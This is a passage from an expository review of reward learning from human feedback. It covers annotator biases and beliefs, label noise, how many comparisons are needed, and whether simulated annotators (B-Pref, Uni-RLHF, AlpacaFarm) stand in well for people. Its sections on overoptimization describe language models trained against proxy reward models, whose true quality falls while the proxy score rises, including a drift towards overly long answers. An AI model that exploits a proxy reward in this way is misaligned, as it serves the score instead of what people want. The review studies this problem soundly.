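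In the table, the fourth column shows whether the target model predicted the answers better than it predicted the control group's. The last column shows whether a learner that assumed people follow the target model reached near-optimal behaviour more often. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues judged this from plots, without a statistical test.

| Intervention | Target model | People (treated/control) | Shift towards the model | Inferred reward |
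|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the figure | Summed reward | 39/42 | Yes, p < 0.01 | Better |
| Display the figure | Regret | 43/42 | Yes, p < 0.01 | Better |
| Training, same task | Summed reward | 10/10 | Yes, p < 0.01 | Worse |
| Training, same task | Regret | 10/10 | Yes, p < 0.01 | Better |
| Training, new task | Summed reward | 10/10 | Yes, p < 0.01 | Better |
| Training, new task | Regret | 10/10 | None | Better |
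| New wording | Summed reward | 9/9 | Small, p < 0.05 | Better |
| New wording | Regret | 9/9 | Not significant | Better |

In the third row, training made people's answers fit the summed-reward model better, but the inferred reward got worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity of summed reward. A human model can therefore become more accurate while the answers become less informative, which is a reason to train people towards the regret model where possible.

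However, training people to judge by regret did not carry over to a new task. People trained on regret reported more trouble concentrating and following the model than those trained on summed reward, so calculating regret may have tired them. They also had less room to improve, because in the new task untrained people's answers already fitted the regret model better than the answers of people trained on summed reward fitted the summed-reward model.

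The direction of these effects is clearer than their size. For the displays, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues needed sets of 500 answers before the treated group's answers were always at least 100 times as likely under the target model as the control group's. A factor of 100 over 500 answers is only 0.9% per answer, but this is for the least favourable set, so the average must be larger. The tests also compare individual answers, with up to 50 from each person, so the p-values for the small groups probably overstate the evidence.

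Differences between the groups may explain part of the benefit. In the display experiment, 46% of the summed-reward group's answers came from a second round designed to remove the ambiguity about the penalty for a move, compared with 21% in the control group. If the analysis used all the answers, some of the improvement in the inferred reward could come from the better mix of questions. In the training experiment, the comprehension and attention checks excluded 9 of 19 controls but only 1 of 11 people trained on regret, so the training may also have taught that group the task more thoroughly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue from their other results that a better grasp of the reward does not explain the effects.

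Wording had less predictable effects when the task involved chance. In a version with tunnels that sent the van to a random place, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people judge by actual results, including luck. Instead, it shifted their judgements significantly towards the regret model, which doesn't count luck. The question written for the regret model had no significant effect.

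### What people believe the machine can do

The regret model assumes that whoever is driving will make the best decisions after the segment ends, but someone judging a machine may doubt this. A road along a cliff is the best route for a perfect driver but a terrible one for a driver who swerves. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) replaced the best possible driver in the regret model with the driver the person imagines.

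The first simulation tested the effect of a wrong belief about how often a machine moves at random. It used a 7-by-7 grid with a goal worth 200 and cliffs worth −200. The machine made a random move some fraction of the time, and a simulated person labelled 100 random trajectories according to the fraction they believed in. The table shows the machine's average return after training.

| Believed share of random moves | Actual share: 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
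|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

In Dandekar and colleagues' results, a correct belief gave the best return in three of the four columns. Believing that a perfect machine made half its moves at random lowered its return by 4.45, compared with 1.09 for believing that a machine with half its moves random was perfect. They nevertheless emphasize the danger of overrating a clumsy machine, which then learns to walk near the cliffs.

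They also prove a limit on the machine's loss for noise-free comparisons of single actions. If the person's belief gives an action a value that differs by δ from its value under the most useful belief, the machine loses at most δ/(1−γ), where γ is the discount rate. At γ = 0.99 the limit is 100δ, so the guarantee is as loose as the earlier ones for false dynamics.

To test whether beliefs affect real people's answers, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people and showed them pairs of clips from a driving simulator. In each of 15 pairs, one car drove faster and the other more cautiously, but both drove legally. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing. After the researchers excluded inattentive participants and randomly removed others to make the groups equal, each group had 46 people.

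People who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect size, Cliff's delta, was 0.31, which Dandekar and colleagues call small. If we pick one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who saw the crash gives the more cautious answers about 66% of the time, counting ties as half. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had watched nothing. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence, so the effect across all answers could differ.

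The crash may also have made people care more about safety, changing their reward rather than their beliefs about the car. The study can't fully separate these explanations, because participants had no assigned reward. But if beliefs are responsible, a learner that ignores them will mistake doubts about the car for a stronger wish for safety. More answers from people who had watched the same crash would not correct that error, and the learned caution could persist after the car had learned to drive well.

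## Reward models for language models: label errors and the number of comparisons

In the delivery task, the learner had to infer only six numbers. A reward model for a language model has to score any answer to any request, so developers use a neural network with millions or billions of adjustable weights and collect far more comparisons. They also have no assigned reward to check the model against. Many experiments therefore replace the annotators with a large reward model, whose scores count as the truth.

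### From pairs of answers to a score

A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and an annotator picks the better one. The reward model reads a prompt with an answer and outputs a single number. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives the training loss for each pair as the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability of the annotator's choice, with β = 1. Each label pushes the chosen answer's score up relative to the other's, and the strength of the push is one minus that probability. If the network already scores the chosen answer higher by 1, the strength is 0.27. If the network correctly scores one answer higher by 3 and a wrong label favors the other, the strength is 0.95. Wrong labels therefore push hardest on the pairs that the network had clearly right.

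Developers then use the scores to improve the answers. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

The loss treats every label as a noisy reading of one shared reward. But annotators may want different things, make the same mistakes, or prefer a long, polished answer without checking whether it is right.

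### How many comparisons developers use

The largest published sets now contain tens of millions of comparisons. *WorldPM* (2025) collected preferences from public forums, trained networks of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million of them, and then fine-tuned those networks on smaller sets of 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 human preferences. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) introduced a set of 40 million pairs, 26 million of them curated, and used it to train eight reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Forum users supplied the preferences in the first set, and language models guided by human labels did much of the judging for the second, so the source of the labels can change as sets get larger.

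The precision of an estimate from a set of this size depends on how many of the comparisons bear on it. Suppose one answer in every pair is longer by a standard amount, and annotators favour the longer answer by b on the log-odds scale. All 26 million comparisons then bear on b, and the standard error of its estimate is about 0.0004. Even a bias of 0.01 exceeds the sampling error after 40,000 comparisons, by the 4/b² rule. But the estimated effect of a detail that matters in only 100 pairs has a standard error of about 0.2, however large the rest of the set is.

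Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, calculated the sampling error for individual answers. They fitted a reward with 2,048 weights to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a public dataset with 1,500 annotators in 75 countries. For two film reviews with estimated rewards of 0.494 and 0.472, the 95% interval for the difference ran from −1.138 to 1.183. When they compared two language models on 805 prompts and counted only statistically clear differences, one model had six more wins than losses.

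However, the interval is probably too wide, because Liu and colleagues added the variances of the two scores as if their errors were independent. Both scores come from the same fitted weights, so some of the error cancels in the difference. They also tried choosing answers by the lower end of each score's interval instead of the score itself. This gave better answers in 17 of 20 settings, according to a separate reward model, but never by more than 4%.

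### A large reward model as the judge

The best-known experiment on the number of comparisons is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). They replaced the annotators with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the answer it scored higher. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and then optimized a language model against each proxy.

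As optimization continued, the gold score first rose and then fell, although the proxy score kept rising. They called this overoptimization. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score closely followed

$$\text{gold score} = d\,(k_1 - k_2\, d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The KL divergence measures how far the chosen answers differ from the language model's usual ones. The constant k₁ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and k₂ sets how strongly its curve bends downwards, so the score peaks at d = k₁/(2k₂). Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results up to n = 1,000, where the KL divergence is about 6, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, where the divergence is about 10.

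With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Above that, more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, and larger proxies generally improved faster. Training four times on the same comparisons did not raise the gold score, while training once on four times as many did. The proxies were therefore limited by the amount of data rather than the amount of training, which points to sampling error. Gao and colleagues add that the threshold of 2,000 may be specific to their setup, because other internal results contradicted the finding that it is about the same for all network sizes.

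This design removes most misspecification error. The gold model scores each answer and always picks the higher-scoring one, so the labels reflect a single preference, with no disagreement between labellers. The proxies share the gold model's GPT-3 architecture, so they can probably imitate its judgements more easily than a person's. The Bradley-Terry model is wrong only in assuming that the labeller sometimes picks the lower-scoring answer, which the gold model never does, and Gao and colleagues rescaled the proxies' scores afterwards to allow for this.

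The gold model was itself trained on human labels. If it learned from them to score long answers higher, a proxy that learned to do the same would count as correct. Gao and colleagues say their main limitation is that the experiment leaves out any gap between what annotators choose and what people actually want. In other experiments, they had seen optimized language models write very long answers where short ones would have been better.

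### When the answers move away from the training data

Independent noise in the proxy's scores can't explain why the gold score fell. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward X plus unrelated noise Z, both normally distributed. When an answer's proxy score is above average, Gao and colleagues show that the true reward is expected to exceed its own average by only a fraction of that amount:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

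If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real, but the true reward still rises with the proxy score. The paper mainly attributes the decline to answers unlike any in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy would keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

Ackermann and colleagues show that more comparisons of the original answers may not fix this. With unlimited comparisons, the network would learn the weights that best fit annotators' judgements of those answers. If no weights reproduce the human reward exactly, different weights would fit the new answers better. The remaining error is approximation error, which comes from the limits of the network.

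Their remedy retrains the reward model on the same labels, giving more weight to pairs that the changed language model is likely to write. On a summarization task, this raised the share of summaries that beat a reference summary from 62.9% to 73.6%, averaged over three runs and judged by a gold model. But most of the gain may not come from the reweighting. In a single-run test, the full method raised the win rate from 59.6% to 71.7%, while changing only the penalty for moving away from the original behaviour raised it to 67.5%. They also flattened the weights so much that a pair a million times more likely under the new model would count less than 2% more.

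### From 600 to 300,000 comparisons

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026). Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192.

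The peak gain grew in line with √(ln M). Their explanation starts from a fact about random draws: the best of m draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 ln m) standard deviations above the mean. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the labels can't help a learner do better than picking the best of those. This gives the limit

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2qM)\}}$$

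where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the permitted KL divergence, and q is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt.

Growth at this rate is very slow. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(ln M) by 1.02, and raising it by the same amount again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. However, for the smallest proxy, a gain proportional to ln M fits almost as well (it explains 99.0% of the variation, against 99.2% for √(ln M)), and under that formula, 150 million comparisons would be enough.

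Aouad and colleagues also ran the experiment with noisy labels, which they sampled from the gold scores using the Bradley-Terry formula. Of these labels, 33.6% differed from the noise-free ones, but the gain still followed √(ln M), with a slightly looser fit. Because the labels fit the Bradley-Terry model by construction, the experiment tests the effect of sampling error. They did not test a bias shared by all the labels.

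Larger sets of comparisons also covered more prompts and gave the network more training. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest set covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The network made one update for every 600 comparisons, so it made a single update on the smallest set and 500 on the largest. Some of the growth may come from the wider range of prompts or the additional training. Each peak was found using the gold score, but a developer with human annotators couldn't find it this way without collecting many more judgements.

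### What random flips cost

Suppose that each label has the same chance ε of coming out the wrong way round. If people would choose answer A with probability p, the recorded labels favour it with probability

$$p' = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p' - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

As long as the label error rate ε is below one half, errors don't reverse any majority, but they multiply its margin by 1 − 2ε. For pairs that are close to even, the random variation stays about the same, so the learner needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons to rank the answers as reliably as it would without errors.

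| Labels flipped at random | Comparisons needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 30% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 50% | No number is enough |

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested the effect of randomly flipping labels in HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons between chatbot answers. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered the reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. With DeBERTa, a fairly small language model, as the base, accuracy stayed above 61% with up to 30% of labels flipped and fell to chance only at 50%. But the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers shrank steadily as more labels were flipped.

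The formula explains why the two measures differ. With 10% flips, a true difference of 0.5 on the log-odds scale appears as 0.4, and a true difference of 5 appears as only 2.1. The order stays the same, so accuracy barely falls, but large differences shrink the most. More data would not correct this shrinkage unless the human model allowed for flips, so random flips cause some misspecification error as well as sampling error. The shrinkage matters in reinforcement learning, where developers weigh the reward against the penalty for changing the language model.

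*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) used graded labels, which also record how strongly the annotator prefers an answer. The reward model trained on clean labels averaged 84.3% on RewardBench, a standard test in which guessing scores 50%. The average was 80.4% with 25% of the labels randomized and 75.7% with 50% randomized. Accuracy fell only a little on safety questions, but more on reasoning and the harder chat questions.

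The same paper also shifted the labels systematically, and the average stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%. The paper describes this shift as a calibration error, which can leave the order of the answers intact, as a wrong β does. The result therefore doesn't show that systematic errors in general are less harmful than random ones, because other systematic errors, such as a preference for long answers, can reverse the order.

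*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) corrupted simulated comparisons at several dataset sizes. Regret rose with the amount of corruption under both the Bradley-Terry model and the Thurstonian model, which differs in assuming normally distributed noise.

### When the wrong labels agree with one another

The share of wrong labels doesn't determine how much harm they do. The next table uses invented numbers to compare two datasets, each with 20% of its labels wrong. A pair is misleading if the worse answer looks better.

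| | Scattered errors | Concentrated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels on ordinary pairs (80% of the set) | 20% | 10% |
| Wrong labels on misleading pairs (20% of the set) | 20% | 60% |
| Wrong labels overall | 20% | 20% |
| Pairs ranked wrongly with unlimited labels | None | 20% |

In the second dataset, most annotators choose the worse answer in every misleading pair.

Real label errors seem to depend on the prompt. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that noise is pervasive in public preference datasets, whatever the source of the labels, and that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. Disagreement reverses a ranking only if the majority prefers the wrong answer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that the state raters are in while they work can bias their labels in one direction. Raters working under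 the same conditions may lean the same way on the same prompts, so the reward model is likely to learn the error.

The harm from a shared bias depends on how widely the answers differ in the irrelevant trait. Suppose that judges score each answer by its true quality plus a liking for its style, without random mistakes, and that style and quality are unrelated and normally distributed. A learner with unlimited labels reproduces the judges' scores exactly, and best-of-n sampling then picks the answer they like most.

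| Spread of the liking for style, relative to quality | Labels that favour the worse answer | Share of the possible gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| Half | 15% | 89% |
| Equal | 25% | 71% |
| Double | 35% | 45% |

The last column is 1/√(1+v²), where v is the relative spread in the first column. In the last row, about as many labels are wrong as in the noisy experiment by Aouad and colleagues. Their theory implies that the loss from the random errors in that experiment becomes negligible as the number of comparisons grows, but in this row more than half of the possible gain is lost however many comparisons are collected.

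The table shows a case that is mild in one respect, because best-of-n sampling can choose only among answers the language model already writes, whereas reinforcement learning can keep making answers longer or more polished as long as the score rises.

A reward model may favor longer answers even when its annotators do not. In *Aligning to Illusions*, a model trained on purely random labels still ranked answers by their length. This bias must come from the network or the training, and more good labels might correct it. If the annotators also prefer longer answers, more of their labels will reinforce the bias.

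*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025), a working paper, offers a theorem relating the harm from biased feedback to the number of questions asked, but its proof does not match its definitions. The paper defines two worlds with opposite rewards on some difficult prompts. Labels favour the better answer with probability ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other. Because the better answer in one world is the worse answer in the other, the labels have the same distribution in both, and no number of questions can distinguish the worlds. Yet the paper claims that a limited number of questions on the difficult prompts is enough. The proof instead treats the labels as favouring opposite answers in the two worlds. The label errors are then ordinary random noise, and the stated lower limit on the loss vanishes as questions are added.

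### Annotators who differ

Annotators can differ in how reliably they judge or in what they want. Liu and colleagues modelled only differences in reliability. They assume that everyone shares one reward and chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, but that the reliability parameter β depends on the person's age, education, familiarity with language models and other traits. In the PRISM data, the estimated β was higher for people aged 35 to 64 than for the baseline group. It was also higher for people somewhat familiar with language models, and lower for people unsure whether they had ever used one directly.

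Ignoring such differences should do limited harm if everyone's β is positive. Each person then chooses the better answer more than half the time, so the better answer wins the majority in any group. The learner misestimates how much better one answer is than the other and gives careless annotators too much weight, which makes it learn more slowly. In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues do not compare their reward with one fitted under a single β, so the results don't show how large either effect is in practice.

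An annotator's estimated β may also be low because their preferences differ from those of most annotators. If most annotators like detailed answers and some prefer brief ones, a model with one shared reward will treat the second group as unreliable, or even as choosing the worse answer on purpose. It will then give their comparisons less weight, although they may be answering carefully.

If annotators want different things, collecting more labels doesn't determine how the learner should combine their preferences. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A by 2 on the log-odds scale and 40% prefer B by 4. A wins 53.6% of the comparisons, so the fitted reward is 0.14 higher for A than for B. The average of the annotators' own rewards is 0.4 higher for B. The results differ because someone who prefers B by 4 already chooses it 98% of the time, so a stronger preference would barely change the labels.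 Whether the fitted reward is wrong depends on how the developer intended to combine people's preferences.

The results in *WorldPM* may reflect this problem. With more training data from forums, its reward models became better at spotting answers with deceptive features. But they did not consistently improve on tests of subjective preference, where a limited number of people or AI systems had supplied the labels. If those judges' tastes differ from the forum users', more forum data would not help. Alternatively, the test labels may be too noisy for an improvement to show.

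### More labels or cleaner ones?

If the errors are random, the table of flips can be used to compare the benefit of correcting labels with that of collecting more. A set of 100,000 comparisons with 25% flips is about as informative as 25,000 clean ones, so correcting every label would help as much as collecting 300,000 more comparisons of the same quality.

Discarding data can even improve a reward model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* identifies 26 million of its 40 million pairs as curated. If 20% of the labels in the full set were randomly flipped, training on only the curated pairs would be better as long as fewer than 13% of their labels were flipped. The paper reports that its curated mixture outperformed all existing preference sets, and that its model with 1.7 billion parameters on average beat the best earlier model with 70 billion.

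*RLTHF* (2025) tested the effect of cleaner labels without adding more. The experimenters reversed the labels that conflicted with a model's output, which made up 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR, a set of comparisons between summaries of online posts. They then trained language models directly on each dataset, with and without the reversals. Both versions improved on the starting model, but the version with reversals led to the larger improvement on both datasets.

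If all the reversals in HH-RLHF were right, a perfect reward model would agree with only 75% of the original labels. A developer who tests reward models against such labels could then mistake a better model for a worse one.

Some of the reversals may be wrong. The model might have reversed labels from annotators who had a minority taste, or who had noticed a fault that it failed to detect. If whoever judged the final answers favoured the same kinds of answer as the model, part of the improvement would only reflect that agreement. Cleaning by a model can remove scattered human errors, but the model's errors are likely to follow a pattern, and applying it to millions of pairs would repeat that pattern throughout the set. A developer would need some labels from people with better judgement than the model to detect this, and even a few hundred could reveal a large bias.

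## How well simulated people stand in for real ones

Most of the results so far come from simulated people, whose true reward is known, unlike that of real people. Chan and colleagues point out that any attempt to establish a real person's true reward relies on assumptions about that person's biases.

A simulation might correctly predict which of several learning methods works best with people, how large the error will be, or what mistakes people make. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. For instance, if every simulated score were ten points too low, the ranking of methods would still be correct, but every score would be wrong.

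### Substitutes for a known reward

| Source of the behaviour | Is the true reward known? | What it can test | What it can't test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed biases | Yes | The effect of a chosen bias at a chosen strength | Whether people have that bias |
| A policy cloned from human data | Only if the experimenter assumes one | The effect of a human model that differs from recorded behaviour | What the people wanted, or what they would do elsewhere |
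| A language model imitating annotators | No, its own judgements count as the truth | Methods that need thousands of judgements of text | Errors that people make and the model doesn't |
| Real people with an assigned reward | Yes, if they adopt it | Mistakes in pursuing or judging a known goal | Mistakes about what they themselves want |

A cloned policy, such as the one Hong and colleagues trained on data from 10 people, can contain biases that nobody has identified. But cloning copies only behaviour, and the clone has few examples to imitate in situations those people rarely encountered.

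The assigned-reward method, used in both the study of β and the delivery task, lets researchers study real human mistakes while comparing the inferred reward with a known answer. Its main weakness is that participants may not fully adopt the assigned reward. For example, if the experimenter assigns a penalty of 1 per step, a participant who finds long routes tedious might act as if the penalty were 1.3. A learner that infers 1.3 is correct about this person, but the experimenter will record an error of 0.3. Excluding people who ignore the instructions, as in the delivery task, reduces this problem but may also remove those who make the largest mistakes.

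The assigned reward also has to be simple enough to explain. Six numbers are manageable, but nobody can write down a complete reward for a good answer to any question. Participants also never have to work out what they want, and many errors may arise at that step when people compare two poems or two pieces of advice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises the possibility that some human labels are "non-attitudes", answers with no settled opinion behind them. Experiments with assigned rewards can't measure how common these are, because participants are told what to prefer.

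### Six programmed teachers

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark for methods that learn from comparisons between short clips of robot behaviour. Earlier tests had mostly used a perfect simulated teacher, who always prefers the clip with the higher total reward. They added mistakes by changing one formula:

$$P(\text{clip 1 over clip 0}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\,\big[r^1_t - r^0_t\big]\right)}$$

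Here H is the length of a clip. The factor γ discounts earlier rewards instead of later ones, to imitate someone who remembers the end of a clip best. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps before the end counts 35% as much as one at the end.

| Teacher | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with more reward |
| Stochastic | Follows the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1 |
| Mistake | Picks the better clip, then reverses the answer 10% of the time |
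| Skip | Gives no answer if both clips earn too little |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the totals are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of the clip (γ = 0.9) |

Two learning methods, tested on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, performed fairly well with the simulated Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers but often performed badly with the Mistake and Stochastic ones. On the harder walking task, the Skip and Equal teachers were more useful than the Oracle.

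Lee and colleagues did not compare any of these teachers with people, so the benchmark can't show whether its ranking of methods would hold outside the simulation. The amount of error is also arbitrary, because the same β of 1 can represent a careful or a careless person, depending on the units of the reward and the length of the clip. If two clips differ in reward by 0.1 per step, the Stochastic teacher picks the worse one 38% of the time for 5-step clips but 0.7% of the time for 50-step clips.

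All six simulated teachers judge a clip only by the reward inside it. In the delivery task, people gave almost as much weight to where a clip ended as to the reward it contained, and no setting of the teachers' formula reproduces that.

### Crowd workers against scripts

Later studies compared people's labels on tasks of this kind with labels from a scripted Oracle. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, found that the two often disagreed, and warned that tests with scripted labels could mislead. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) reports that two learning methods did about as well with scripted labels as with human ones, while a third did much worse.

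Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) made the largest of these comparisons in *Uni-RLHF*. They hired about 100 crowd workers with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning to compare clips, then trained separate reward models on the workers' labels and on scripted labels. Each reward model was either a simple network that scores each step alone or a transformer that also uses earlier steps in the clip. The reward model scored a fixed set of recorded behaviour, and one of three standard algorithms (IQL, CQL or TD3BC) learned a policy from the scored data.

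The next table gives average scores over nine walking and running tasks, where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert behaviour according to the benchmark's own reward.

| Method | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|
| TD3BC, simple network | 74.8 | 51.9 |
| IQL, simple network | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| IQL, transformer | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| TD3BC, transformer | 63.3 | 71.8 |
| CQL, transformer | 52.1 | 55.7 |
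| CQL, simple network | 50.9 | 50.1 |

A researcher who used scripted labels would have picked the method in the first row, which ranks fifth of six with crowd labels. The rank correlation between the two columns is only 0.37, where 1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones. It is 0.89 for six maze tasks and 0.94 for nine tasks with a robot hand, so whether the ranking carries over depends on the task. Each score averages only three training runs, so some of the reversals may be due to chance.

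Averages can also hide how large the errors are. In the second row, the average scores with scripted and crowd labels are almost identical, but on individual tasks the two scores differ by 5 points on average. The crowd labels led to a score 17 points higher on one hopping task and 13 points lower on another.

In each of five Atari games, Yuan and colleagues found that crowd labels gave better results than scripted ones, even though the script never mislabels a clip by its own standard. Three of the differences are too small to matter, but in Breakout the score was 33.5 with crowd labels and 3.0 with scripted ones. The researchers suggest that people notice details that a simple sum of rewards misses. For example, a player who returns the ball just before a Breakout clip ends may have scored no more points in it than one who misses, but a person can see which is playing better. In three driving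 tasks, the average success rate was 71% with crowd labels, 63% with scripted ones and 70% with a reward the researchers designed by hand.

The workers were atypical annotators, though, because they received a description of the task, standards for judging it and five worked examples, and the researchers discarded labels from people who did badly on test questions. In a trial on one driving task, this procedure raised agreement with the researchers' own labels to 98%. It is close to assigning the workers a reward, so the results provide little evidence about people who judge by their own standards.

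Results with real people also vary between studies. On four maze tasks, Kim and colleagues trained networks on human labels and got an average of 20 with the simple network and 49 with the transformer. In the data from Yuan and colleagues, the corresponding figures for the same algorithm are 52 and 51. The labels and software differed, so the comparison does not isolate differences between the two groups of people. Still, a mismatch between a simulation and one human dataset may be no larger than the mismatch between two human datasets.

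In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) proposed a method that learns from ratings such as "bad" or "good" instead of comparisons, and tested it against an older one. Their simulated raters sorted clips into classes by fixed reward thresholds. The researchers then asked eight people for 100 ratings on one or both of two robot tasks. People used from 4 to 12 classes and often gave different ratings to clips with similar rewards, which the simulated raters never did.

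With human ratings, the new method still outperformed the other on both tasks, and its results were close to those with simulated ratings. The simulation therefore correctly predicted which method was better and roughly how well it would do, even though it left out the inconsistencies of real raters. But predicting the better of two methods is an easy test, since a random guess would be right half the time.

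### Language models as annotators

Scripts can't judge free text, so *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced human annotators with language models. Each of its 13 simulated annotators was a different prompt for one of three OpenAI models of the time. For training, the researchers also flipped a quarter of the labels at random to imitate people's inconsistency. Labelling 1,000 pairs this way cost $6, compared with $300 for crowd workers.

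To test the simulation, the researchers trained language models on 10,000 simulated labels and had simulated annotators judge the results. They then repeated the experiment with people providing the labels and judging the results. The win rate is how often judges preferred a model's answer to that of Davinci003, an OpenAI model. "Gain" is the increase in win rate over the starting model, in percentage points.

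| Method | Win rate, simulated | Win rate, people | Gain, simulated | Gain, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 36.7% | 44.3% | – | – |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 46.8% | 55.1% | 10.1 | 10.8 |
| Best of 1,024 answers | 45.0% | 50.7% | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Training on best-of-n answers | 41.9% | 45.7% | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| More example answers, no feedback | 39.2% | 40.7% | 2.5 | −3.6 |
| Training on the preferred answer of each pair | 36.6% | 37.9% | −0.1 | −6.4 |

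Simulated and real people rank the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.94 for these six models and 0.98 when four ready-made models are added. The longer list is an easier test because it ranges from a model with no instruction training to GPT-4, and almost any judge could rank those two correctly.

The simulated win rates differ from the human ones by an average of 6 points over all ten models. Simulated annotators prefer Davinci003's answers to PPO's, while people prefer PPO's. The simulation predicts the gain from PPO almost exactly, but it predicts no loss from training on preferred answers, which lowered the human-judged win rate by 6.4 points. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the smaller discrepancies in the gains may be noise.

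Settings tuned on simulated labels don't carry over to human labels either. The best penalty for moving away from the original model was 0.02 with human labels and 0.002 with simulated ones.

### Does added noise make the annotators more human?

The random flips had a large effect on whether simulated annotators reproduced the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues had described. With human labels, win rates rose and then fell as training pushed the reward model's score higher. The noisy simulated annotators produced the same pattern, but a single GPT-4 prompt without added noise did not. That prompt agreed with people on single pairs about as often as another person did, yet it could still mislead a researcher about which method was better. It favored picking the best of 1,024 answers over PPO by a wide margin, when people preferred PPO.

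Dubois and colleagues suspect that variability in human labels partly causes overoptimization. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because they tried flipping 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of simulated labels and chose 25%, the lowest rate that produced the effect. Gao and colleagues also found overoptimization with labels that contained no random errors. Noise is one way to produce the pattern, but the match between simulated and human results doesn't show that human labels produce it for the same reason.

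Real people's mistakes probably cluster on pairs that are hard to judge, whereas the flips affect easy and hard pairs alike. The simulated annotators shared two human tendencies. People preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and the simulated annotators 64%. For answers containing a list, the figures were 69% and 63%. But the simulated annotators also favoured whichever answer came first in the prompt and answers written by their own underlying model. Randomizing the order cancels the bias towards the first answer.

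It is harder to say how often simulated and human annotators systematically disagree. Dubois and colleagues found that the majority vote of four simulated annotations differed from that of four human ones on 38% of pairs, which they regard as low. Some of this difference must be due to chance, since people also disagree with one another, but how much depends on how their disagreement is spread across the pairs.

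| Assumption about the pairs | Difference expected by chance | Pairs on which the groups favour opposite answers |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs are equally hard | About 25% | About a quarter |
| People are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest | 35% | About 3% |

These are rough calculations from the reported disagreement within each group. The published figures fit both assumptions, so the systematic error could be slight or severe.

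Another of their results suggests that it matters. They used PPO to train models on labels from three sources and asked people to judge all the models.

| Source of the labels | Win rate according to people |
|---|---|
| People | 55% |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Noisy simulated annotators | 43% |
| None (starting model) | 44% |

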